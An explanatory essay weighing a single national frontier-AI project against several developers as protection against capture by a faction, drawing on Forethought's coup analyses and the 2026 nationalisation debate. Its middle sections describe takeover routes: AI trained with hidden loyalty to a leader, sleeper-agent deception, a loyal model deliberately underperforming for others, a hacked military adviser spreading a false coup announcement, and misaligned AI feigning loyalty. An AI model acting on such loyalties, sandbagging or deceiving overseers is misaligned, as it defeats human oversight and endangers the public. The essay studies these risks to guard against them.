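# Spreading Frontier AI Development Across Many Developers as a Safeguard Against Capture

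## One national project or many developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software or suggesting an experiment. A system at the frontier one year has usually fallen behind it by the next. In the United States, the developers that train these systems are a few private companies, which compete with one another for customers and staff. Since about 2024, a growing number of people have debated whether this should continue. Some want the government to combine the work into a single national project. Others think several separate developers are safer, because no president, agency or group of insiders could then control the technology alone.

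### Why so few organisations train it

A frontier model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are meaningless at the start of training. The developer's computers give the model a stretch of text, compare its guess about the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat this for trillions of words. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are an enormous number of steps.

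Engineers count that arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to notify the government of plans to train any model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The order lasted only until January 2025. A good AI chip of 2024 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need a little over 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand chips would need about four months. In practice they would take longer, because chips fail and wait for data from one another.

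Developers pay for larger training runs because these have fairly reliably produced more capable models, although Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that researchers still do not understand the relationship well. She cites a forecast that by 2030 developers will be able to train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model for most of 2023. Few organisations can afford that many chips and the buildings, cooling and dedicated power supply they need.

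At the end of 2026 the main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, though the list could be longer, since Microsoft and Amazon also train large models. The heads of the five main developers and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord is voluntary and deals mostly with internal and external auditors who would assess safety. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

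### The proposal for one project

The best-known call for a national effort stands first among the key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (Those are two different bars, and the second is a good deal higher. Many writers keep the word superintelligence for it.)

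The commissioners named two instruments: authority for the executive branch to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" for the goods that AI depends on. DX is the Defense Department's highest priority rating for orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. When chips are scarce, the rating could matter more than the contracts, because the favoured project would get its chips before other buyers.

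The Commission wrote of companies in the plural and never proposed that only one project should be allowed to train models, although the name "Manhattan Project" suggests a single secret laboratory. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project also relied on contracts with industry. DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman did run the large wartime plants, and they tried several ways of making bomb fuel at once. But they all answered to one general, and the United States had no second bomb project.

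In a strictly centralised project, only one project in a country or alliance may train the most capable systems. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how such a project might arise under direct US government control without anyone buying or seizing a company. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president compel firms to accept national defence contracts and control how scarce materials, services and facilities are distributed in the market. A president could use these powers to reserve the necessary computing power for a government project, which would in effect ban everyone else from frontier training. She writes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

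Some people favour a single national project because developers could pool their chips and stop racing one another, and because there would be fewer places to guard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, which suggests that companies may be unable to keep a determined foreign state from stealing a model's weights without government help. She takes no position on whether centralising is wise, but she proposes safeguards in case it happens. These include a board with binding authority from Congress, protected channels for dissent, and response plans for several emergencies, including an internal power grab.

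Kuiken's reasoning doesn't cover that last emergency. When Axios asked him about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said there were risks along the way, but "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That is easy to accept as a choice between two governments, but it doesn't address which Americans would control AGI or what anyone else could do if they abused that control.

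### The nationalisation debate of 2026

In March 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the military's use of Anthropic's models moved the question from policy papers into ordinary politics. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned his peers that an industry that threatened white-collar jobs and snubbed the military was inviting nationalisation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had long thought building AGI might be better as a government project, though he didn't think it very likely on the current path.

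Senator Bernie Sanders then proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a public wealth fund. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it judged bad for citizens. *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a reply in the libertarian magazine Reason, rejected the plan's premise that the public is owed a share because AI learned from everybody's books, code and conversations, arguing that influence does not create ownership. It also pointed out that the Trump administration had already taken about 10 percent of Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, so support for public stakes was not confined to the left.

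Adam Thierer made a broader case against nationalisation in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in June by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He opposed both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, because both assume that AI is too important to leave to competition and decentralised experiment. He argued that markets are how people find out which ideas work. Once government co-owns the systems, officials have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and he thinks they will choose badly. He also warned of dangers to speech and freedom, but he relied mainly on the argument about innovation.

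The most uncompromising version of the opposing case came on 30 October, almost five months after Thierer wrote. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs could not be trusted to hold. He cited a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do a billion dollars' damage. He took this as permission to harm up to 50 people, a polemical description of the threshold for one regulatory power. His stronger evidence came from within the industry, where an Anthropic researcher had just put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Some readers, one of them thinking of France's costly nationalisations of the 1980s, took the column for a bailout proposal.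 Ackerman replied three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

Ackerman fears that a few owners will control AI, and Thierer fears that a few officials will. Neither settles how many developers there should be, because ownership is a separate matter. A state could confiscate five companies and run them as five rival laboratories, and a private monopoly could centralise development without state help. Under the Sanders plan, the companies would stay formally separate, but one shareholder would hold a large block of shares in each.

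Many positions lie in between. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with subsidies, procurement, allocations of computing power and security vetoes rather than a seizure, and he thinks it has already begun by that standard. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, draws on the example of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public corporation that took over a federal dam and power works after Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for them. A similar approach today would give the public sector a larger role in computing power, electricity and data, and in models for sensitive fields such as codebreaking, while private companies would still do much of the rest.

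### Several developers, and the ARPA model

Distributed development means that several separate developers build frontier AI. The present American arrangement is one form of it, in which companies train models at their own expense. Government can also pay for a distributed effort, and the usual template is the Advanced Research Projects Agency, ARPA, which the Defense Department set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. (It is now DARPA, with "Defense" in front.)

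ARPA works mostly through outsiders. It hires programme managers, often scientists or engineers, for terms of a few years and gives each one a budget and considerable freedom. A manager picks a technical goal that looks only just reachable and pays several outside organisations, known as performers, to pursue it by different routes. The manager stops paying performers that miss their milestones, moves money towards those making progress, and closes the programme if none are. The manager doesn't need to know in advance which route is right, and a failed one costs comparatively little. The US government later copied this model for intelligence, energy and health research.

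Under this approach, an agency might pay half a dozen developers to train separate frontier AI systems towards the same capability and safety goals, and drop those that fell short. No such programme exists, and its developers would all depend on one funder. The nearest large effort in 2026 is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science and does not aim to build frontier models. American officials have compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but it spreads the work across hundreds of teams. According to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit bodies 4. The programme also drops weak projects on a short cycle, much as venture capitalists do, and some scientists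 worry about the effect on long-term basic research.

### What distributed development does not require

People often confuse distributed development, in which several organisations can build frontier systems, with the publication of model weights. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it after release. But five companies could each develop frontier models without releasing the weights, and a single national project could publish everything it made.

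The engineering term "distributed training" adds to the confusion. It means splitting the training of one model across many machines, sometimes in different cities. Each site processes its share of the data, and the sites regularly exchange updates so that they end up with the same model parameters. The result is one model, which a single organisation may control, while rival developers may rent computers in the same building.

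Having many developers also does not mean leaving them alone. Even Thierer accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is much stricter. The group's forecasters had earlier predicted that the race between companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In their preferred future, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The scenario has far more developers and far tighter rules than exist now. The United States in late 2026 has a handful of developers and few federal rules. Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, and the Associated Press reports that some advocates want compulsory audits for every frontier developer.

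### The argument and the objection

Spreading frontier AI development across several independent developers of similar strength is meant to protect against factions, groups that pursue their own power against the rights or interests of everyone else. If a faction takes over one of these developers, the others can still resist, whereas if it takes over the only project, nobody outside has comparable means to contest or reverse its control.

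The objection to having many developers is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. Each additional developer is another place from which a dangerous model can leak, and competition gives each of them a reason to rush safety work.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared a single project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Its researchers expected a single project to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps by less than it first appears, since regulation could also reduce racing. They could not decide whether it would make theft less likely, because one project has fewer systems to protect but would probably attract heavier and earlier attacks. Their best guess, which they called very uncertain, was that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power.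 They held more firmly that nobody should be very confident centralising would be good.

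## What it would mean for a faction to capture frontier AI

A faction captures frontier AI when it gains control that others cannot contest or reverse. This is narrower than what the two sides in the nationalisation debate fear, much of which would be lawful and fairly ordinary. Control means deciding what the systems do, who may use them and what developers train the next ones to do. Others can contest that control if they can block a particular use of it, for example through a court order, a budget vote, a mass resignation or a rival system of similar strength. They can reverse it if they can take it away altogether.

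Nearly all control can be challenged in principle, so it matters a great deal how long a challenge takes. A US antitrust case can last for years. Once AI systems do most of the research on their successors, a delay of months before outsiders get the newest model could mean an enormous gap in capability, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025). If a faction has already exploited such a gap, a court ruling against it would not undo much of what it had done.

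A faction could also control the technology without seizing the government, at least for a while. Coups are a particular worry because a government is normally the body that could take the technology back.

### What falls outside the definition

A company with 90% of the customers dominates its market, but the customers can leave and the government can regulate the company or break it up. Davidson and his colleagues describe a scenario in which a company escapes these limits. It automates its own research and then its whole workforce, invents years of technology in months, and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that neutralise key officials. The company had dominated for some time, but it captured the technology only when the government could no longer enforce a break-up, and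 nobody outside the company knew when that happened.

Capture in this sense differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the agency that regulates it. A leading developer might lobby for licensing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Such rules could help it lengthen its lead, but a legislature can repeal them.

An AI system might also take control itself, in pursuit of goals that nobody meant to give it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists this separately from "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence. The remedies differ, because alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend, reduces the risk of AI takeover but does nothing about an operator with bad intentions. The two kinds of takeover could combine if a misaligned system pretended to be loyal to a leader, won a coup for him and then got rid of him.

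Governments can also abuse AI without anyone seizing power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six surveillance, policing and military systems from design to use, among them American licence-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. It finds that central systems run by security and military bodies often escape formal oversight, and that fragmented systems also escape it because responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody answers for the result. The study relies on public evidence about secretive systems, so it has gaps, but its cases are a good reason not to treat capture as the only danger. A country with ten independent frontier developers could still use ordinary AI to harass a minority.

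### Why rulers have needed other people

Davidson and his colleagues start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Each of these groups therefore has some power to refuse.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson used Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. A general planning a coup therefore has to convince each unit that all the others have already accepted it, which is why plotters seize radio stations. A tenth of the army can win if the rest do nothing because they are unsure of one another. But the plotters then have to govern, and Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that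 it handed power back.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Democracies have been more vulnerable to executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own office one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader also needs helpers, and must keep giving them justifications they can accept.

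A faction could do without human helpers if AI could do their jobs. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots in place of soldiers and labourers. The authors wrote in April 2025 that such systems were far beyond the AI of the day, though they thought a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of one by 2030. They identify three risk factors.

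One form of capture is an AI workforce loyal to a single person, trained to put that person's instructions above the law or the institution's purpose. A company might openly train the AI that replaces its senior engineers to follow any legal instruction, and many actions that would help a coup are legal. In an army, the problem could come from vague rules. If designers train a robot to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, it may carry out an illegal order.

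A faction could also capture frontier AI through secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve the public but is secretly disposed to serve a particular person or group. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 some researchers considered such deception basic and easy to discover, but expected it to get harder to find, especially if the developer has much better AI than its auditors have. Compromised models could also pass the loyalty on to the models they help train, so a change made inside a laboratory could end up in weapons years later.

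The last is exclusive access, where a few people can use powerful capabilities that nobody else has. Rising costs could reduce the number of developers, and access within each one could narrow for good reasons, such as keeping a superhuman hacking tool from the public. But a chief executive can demand unrestricted use to save time, and a president can demand it for national security. Once AI does the research, fewer employees need the best models for their work, so fewer people would notice how leaders were using them.

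Each of these makes the others easier. Obedient AI staff will insert a secret loyalty that human engineers might have reported. A leader with exclusive access to a model can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. And a secretly loyal model can underperform for everyone except its master, which gives him exclusive access to its full abilities even when others appear to have the same model.

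### A head of government

A president could carry out most of a capture in the open. He already lawfully commands the armed forces, and a crisis with a rival power would give him a reason to replace soldiers quickly with autonomous weapons. If someone asked whose orders the machines should follow, he could answer that weapons have always done what their operators told them and that he is the commander-in-chief.

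Meanwhile the president puts AI into the civilian agencies that follows his directives first and does little to check whether they are legal. Officials who used to stall or talk to reporters lose their jobs. Cheap AI labour also lets him enforce laws the government never had the staff to enforce, and he can choose to do so against opponents. Then he starts to ignore the courts. When crowds gather, he sends robots to clear the streets, a job soldiers might have refused. Davidson expects such a president to use as little force as he can, because he would still want to look legitimate, and it would be hard to say exactly when the coup took place.

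Davidson thinks a robot army of this kind would plainly violate the purpose of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. He also thinks a president could succeed this way without a superhuman strategist, because the strategy is obvious. He is less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough without loyal systems in the army and the agencies.

### An agency or military command

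A general or agency head has a weaker claim to obedience than a president and would probably depend more on exclusive access. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the armed forces still consist largely of people, but most of them consult the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few officers with clearance for the most advanced hacking tools become convinced that the civilian government is endangering the country. They break into the adviser and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, then occupy the key buildings. They don't need robot soldiers. The adviser serves the same purpose as a captured radio station, but each officer hears the announcement from a source he trusts.

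In another fictional scenario, set in 2030, Dr Nathan Reeves heads a single government project and gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse his work, he has every later system built with a hidden loyalty to himself. Outside experts test the systems and find nothing, because they have no comparable technology. The army adopts the systems, and when the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. He thinks he is preventing a disaster. Someone can capture frontier AI without setting out to become a dictator, so safeguards that screen only for malicious intent could miss a person like Reeves.

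### Insiders at a developer

A company's leaders would have the best AI but no authority over any army, so they would have to work in secret. A chief executive could replace employees with AI that follows his instructions, then order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him and train that generation to pass the company's tests. Knowing exactly what the testers look for would help him, which is a reason for a company to keep its training and testing teams apart. The company would sell the systems widely, and defence contractors would use them to design weapons. If the finished weapons were also loyal to him, he could command them whenever he chose.

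There is little precedent for a company taking over its own state. American fruit companies helped to arrange coups in poor countries, but Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its weapons to seize power at home. He points out that such a company would have needed soldiers to use the weapons and would have had to collude with the other suppliers. He adds that autonomous weapons could remove the first obstacle and a very concentrated AI industry could remove the second.

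The remaining obstacles are technical and look substantial. Somebody may keep a copy of the model and find the hidden loyalty five years later with a better test. Real armed forces would use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one model in many bodies, and the loyalty would have to carry over into the design of each. Military reviewers already look for foreign sabotage and might also find domestic sabotage. For these reasons, Davidson thinks a company faces much greater technical obstacles than a president, who can defend each step as legitimate at the time.

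### How likely it is, and what critics can say

Davidson told Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He put the chance of AI itself taking over at roughly the same level. He thought several of the conditions for a coup were fairly likely: very few companies would develop superintelligent systems, their leaders or the government would control those systems with few checks, and those people would want somewhat more power than they had. He was more doubtful that anyone would go as far as ordering that an AI be given a secret loyalty before safeguards existed, and that the scheme would then work.

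He put two such steps at 40 percent each, which makes 16 percent together, and less after accounting for the chance that the likelier conditions fail. During the interview he wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a president are separate routes to a coup. Episode notes for another interview, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, apply the 10 percent estimate to a 30-year period, but he gave AXRP no date. The estimate is very sensitive to guesses. If each doubtful step is put at 20 percent, the product is 4 percent.

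Filan pressed him on why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop the plot. If the plotters have exclusive access to the best AI, everyone else's is worse. Loyal systems inside the state are hard to counter even for a critic with an equally good model, because he can't load it onto the army's robots and it has no legal authority to issue permits or count votes.

Filan also suggested that a company planning a takeover should fear its own AI, because a system that can deceive everyone else might be deceiving the company too. Davidson replied that a system able to deceive is not necessarily inclined to, and that the company might have private tests it had never trained the system to pass. But he conceded part of the point, because a coup requires the company to push its AI into the army faster than it otherwise would, and a company that took misalignment seriously would hesitate to do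 that.

A more practical objection is that a leader strong enough to stage a coup may also be strong enough to cancel the proposed safeguards. These include writing rules against assisting coups into the documents that define a model's behaviour, auditing models for secret loyalties, and sharing capabilities with independent bodies. Proponents accept this, but answer that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that a government cannot change its suppliers' contract terms by itself. The first answer seems right, but the second is weaker, given the US president's powers under the Defense Production Act.

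Strictly law-abiding AI also has a drawback. Filan observed that the United States began with an illegal act, and asked whether machines that always enforce the law would make such acts impossible. Davidson agreed that this might lock in too much. If California tried to secede, today's soldiers and officials would each have to decide what to do, whereas an automated army would have some response built in, even if nobody had thought about it. He suggested training AI to predict how Supreme Court justices would rule if they were acting in good faith, though someone would still have to define good faith.

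### Hard cases

Suppose Congress passes an emergency law and the president uses it to direct every developer. He now legally controls all frontier AI, but he hasn't yet captured it if Congress can end the arrangement, the courts can enforce limits on it, and voters can replace him. Legality alone doesn't rule out capture, because he can use a lawful power to disable the people who could withdraw it. His motives are a poor test too, since outsiders can't inspect them and he may well believe he is protecting the country. Better tests are whether Congress and the courts can see what the systems are doing, and whether officials and the systems would still obey a ruling against him. If he has replaced the officials with AI that puts his directives first, he has captured the technology even if he hasn't yet defied anyone.

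A founder with voting control is an easier case. Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. But he controls only one developer among several, and regulators, courts, employees and competitors can all still get in his way, so he has captured a company rather than frontier AI. His voting control does remove one of the few internal checks on an insider plot, and it would be much more worrying if Meta were the only company at the frontier.

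Several developers might also act as a cartel. If they fixed prices, that would be a matter for antitrust law. If they publicly agreed to slow down until safety work caught up, legislators could object and any member could leave. But if they secretly agreed to keep their strongest systems from everyone else, and used them to steer elections or make the government dependent on them, they would be a single faction. Several companies can therefore take part in capture together, and there can be fewer people making the decisions than there are companies. Such a conspiracy would be fragile because any member could gain a great deal by exposing the others, but less so if a few executives could carry it out without telling their staff.

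The last case is a developer that refuses a lawful government order, as Anthropic's critics accused it of doing in 2026. A refusal leaves control of the technology where it was, and the government can usually go to court, change the law or buy from someone else. If the company obeys the final judgment, it has contested the state's power by ordinary means, as one would want a developer to do when a faction controls the government. The same refusal would be alarming from a company that was the army's only supplier and could ignore the courts without consequence. To tell whether anyone has captured the technology, an observer should look at what the government can still do after the refusal, rather than at whether they like the order.

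## The case for many developers, premise by premise

When one developer refuses an order, the government can usually buy from another. The case for many developers relies on the same ability to switch. If a faction captures one company, courts, legislators, soldiers and customers can turn to its rivals. This protects people only if five premises hold.

1. A faction that captures one developer does not thereby gain control of the others.
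2. The others are close to the captured developer in capability.
3. The others are independent of the captor.
4. The others would notice what had happened and be willing to resist.
5. The others could resist in time.

If all the premises hold, a faction that controls one company hasn't captured frontier AI, because others can still contest its control. If any premise fails, adding developers gives little protection.

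### What the premises require

The premise that capturing one developer doesn't bring the others with it is fairly safe on the day of the capture, since the companies keep separate weights, staff and computers. An insider who takes over OpenAI doesn't get Anthropic's models. The premise gets weaker the longer he stays in control, because he could use OpenAI's resources to capture its rivals, for example by breaking into their computers with a superhuman hacking tool or by earning enough to buy the companies.

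How close the other developers must be in capability depends on what they have to do. An engineer who learns that a competitor's chief executive has replaced his safety team with obedient AI can tell a journalist without needing any AI. Finding a secret loyalty in the competitor's model probably takes tools about as good as the ones that hid it. Defending a government network against the competitor's best hacking system may take an even better system, if attack is easier than defence. A company eight months behind could therefore be capable enough for some of these tasks but not others.

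Independence is the premise that a head of government can most easily defeat, because a president has some authority over both Google and Meta, whereas an executive at Google has none over Meta.

Depending on the captor, the harder problem may be noticing a capture or being willing to resist it. If insiders secretly take over a company, its rivals would probably want to expose them, but rivals can test only what the company sells, and it may never sell the dangerous system. If a president takes control openly, everyone will see it, but companies may not object for fear of losing their government contracts.

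Rival developers can't arrest anyone. They can publish what they find, refuse to supply the captor, or give Congress, the courts and loyal parts of the armed forces an AI system of similar strength. All of these depend on other people, who may need weeks or months to act, and in that time a captor whose AI does its own research could pull further ahead.

### What a single project would remove

In Forethought's comparison of one project with several, Davidson and Hadshar considered what would be lost if the government merged the existing projects or closed all but the leader. They focused on the United States because they expected AGI soon enough that only America and China would have plausible developers.

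Consolidation would most obviously remove rival developers. The surviving project would have more resources than any one company had before, and fewer people outside it would have both the expertise to recognise wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. It would also lose a commercial reason to prove that its models serve society rather than their makers. These points support the premise that other developers would notice a capture and object. However, Davidson and Hadshar mention that fierce competition could also give a chief executive an excuse to move fast and skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty.

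The public would also have less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell better products, sooner and to more people, or lose customers. A project without competitors could keep its best systems for itself, and that exclusive access makes a coup easier. Some commenters doubted that this mattered much. One thought that capabilities would spread anyway and that people could wait a few more years. Hadshar replied that she was worried about a very large gap in power between those who had the technology and those who didn't, not about the delay itself. She thought such a gap could make totalitarianism more likely even if it was brief.

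Another reader pointed out that a monopolist has a strong reason to sell, because it can charge far more than its costs. Hadshar replied that it could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the strongest to entrench its lead. The reader mostly accepted this, but had also raised a stranger possibility, in which several equal developers all choose not to sell. Suppose preparing a model for sale costs $10 million, and a lone seller would make $100 million. If several companies sell, competition pushes prices down to running costs and each loses its $10 million, so they might all prefer that nobody sells. Hadshar thought that one of them would eventually sell because they all need revenue, and the reader agreed that the scenario was unlikely. That seems right for ordinary products, but less clearly so for a capability that is worth more to its owner unsold.

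Finally, a single project would be closer to the government. Davidson and Hadshar expect every developer to work closely with Washington, but the president's attention is limited, so with fewer projects each would get more of it. The project would gain resources unrelated to AI, such as the state's legal powers, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. This argument works well for day-to-day supervision, which takes up officials' time, but it is weaker for a single order, which a president can send to five companies almost as easily as to one.

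All this would make it easier for a small group to seize power permanently. Even if nobody does, Davidson and Hadshar think fewer people would have a say in what the future looks like. How much centralising would concentrate power depends partly on how many companies there would otherwise be. If the market were going to shrink to two companies anyway, merging them would concentrate power less than merging six. They also describe a case in which centralising would spread power out. Several American developers might get so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, whereas a slow, bureaucratic national project might let China keep up. They put little weight on this case because it depends on so many conditions.

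### Where they could be wrong

Davidson and Hadshar called centralising "probably net bad" but listed seven ways they might be wrong, some of which concern the supposed benefits of a single project. The government might be able to secure one project against theft but not several, and they say they aren't security experts. Regulators may fail to restrain racing between American companies. China might also not speed up in response to an American national project, for example because it lacks the chips, in which case centralising could lengthen the American lead and reduce racing.

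Other doubts are about how they weighed the risks. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do, and had not modelled how this risk compares with the danger of concentrated power. Someone who thinks AI takeover is much more likely could accept their whole argument about coups and still want one project. They also allow that somebody might design a single project that manages the risk of a coup, although they had seen no convincing plan for one. And a good single project might be politically achievable even if every achievable arrangement with several projects is bad.

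Finally, centralisation might happen whatever anyone prefers. Training might become too expensive for more than one project. But they note that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. A developer whose AI improves itself might also leave everyone else behind. To prevent that, they suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models near its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. They think measures like these could make the risk of one developer dominating the world very low, but the leader would still be very powerful, and someone would have to enforce the rules against it.

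### One captured developer or all of them

A made-up example shows how much depends on the premises. Suppose there are five developers, and over some period a faction has a 0.1 chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it captures all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The chance that it captures at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Compared with a single project that has the same 0.1 chance of capture, five developers make total capture ten thousand times less likely, but they make the capture of at least one about four times as likely.

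| What a faction must capture to get its way | Chance with five developers |
|---|---|
| Any one of them | 0.41 |
| The leader in particular | 0.1 |
| At least three | 0.009 |
| All five | 0.00001 |

Which row applies depends on whether capturing one developer is enough. If the developers are evenly matched and each can block the others, the faction needs most or all of them. If one is far ahead, the faction needs only that one, so the chance is 0.1, the same as with a single project. If any one captured developer could do irreparable damage before anyone reacted, the risk with five developers would be about four times the risk with one.

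The other developers don't have to stop a captor every time. With five developers, the chance of losing control is roughly 0.41 times the chance that the others fail to stop the captor. The single project's chance is 0.1, so on these numbers five developers are safer only if the others would stop a captor more than about 76 percent of the time. That is demanding, because the four premises after the first would each have to be about 93 percent likely, given that the ones before them held.

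The comparison assumes that a single project would be no easier or more tempting to capture than any one company, which biases it against distributed development. Davidson and Hadshar give reasons to doubt this assumption. If the single project's chance of capture were 0.3, the other companies would need to stop the captor only about 27 percent of the time for distributed development to be equally safe. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. The 0.00001 figure is the least trustworthy because it assumes that captures are independent, and it would be meaningless if a president commandeered all five companies at once.

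### More developers, more chances to fail

Some of the sharpest replies to Davidson and Hadshar use the arithmetic of the table's top row. One reader, using figures they admitted were made up, gave thieves a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. Thieves targeting three companies would have to divide their efforts, so the reader cut their chance to 33 percent for each. The chance of at least one successful theft was still 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. Another critic said that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Hadshar's partial answer was that each project only has to be secure enough, and she expected the government to be able to bring two to five projects up to the top levels of security.

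The first reader made the same argument about AI that escapes human control, comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. If one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe that the aligned ones can't prevent, people should build as few AGIs as possible, and more developers will build more of them even if none is racing. Hadshar replied that building more AGIs also means more attempts at getting alignment right, and that a misaligned system would worry her more if it were alone than if it had powerful aligned systems around it.

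Davidson went further and argued that one good developer might rescue the rest. It could share a way of aligning advanced AI, publish strong evidence that ordinary training produces dangerous systems, or show that careful development can be profitable. Even if alignment solutions stayed secret, he thought the odds would be better with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with one project that had a two-in-five chance of solving it. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, and guessed that the three achievements, if they happened, would have 75, 30 and 20 percent chances, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe.

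Davidson thought the good developer would win for the next few years, but that the balance could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. In 2025, after several companies had released models that lied to users and customers had gone on using them, he said he was somewhat more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six. This is a much narrower claim than "the more the better", and it fits the made-up example, in which each extra developer adds another target.

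The two sides also disagreed about what counts as centralising. The critic argued that rules strict enough to limit the draws would amount to centralisation, because one body would decide who could train what. Davidson used the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. His usage is more helpful for the question of capture. A regulator can block a training run, and a corrupt one can favour its friends, but it has no frontier model to use against anybody.

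Another reader challenged the whole argument about capture, on the grounds that people with concentrated power are a danger only if people remain in control of the AI. If the step from human-level to superhuman systems is short, the reader argued, it hardly matters how many other projects were close, and the outcome depends on the quality of whichever gets there first. Hadshar answered that centralising might not help even then, because it could worsen the race with China. She also wasn't sure that a human dictatorship would be better than rule by AI. But the reader was right that the premises about parity and time assume a transition gradual enough for a project close behind the leader to make a difference.

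### One project with internal checks

Someone could accept the danger of capture and still prefer a single project, believing that internal checks would constrain it as well as rivals could. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a project in which technical teams would have to persuade a supermajority of a civilian board of experts that a model was safe before training it, using it internally or giving it wider permissions. She models the board's membership on the body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities, whose five members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party.

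She would also let any technical employee stop a training run immediately, but more senior people would have to approve longer pauses. Staff who disagreed with their managers could appeal anonymously to a panel through a representative, and a separate audit team would look for failures in the safety work.

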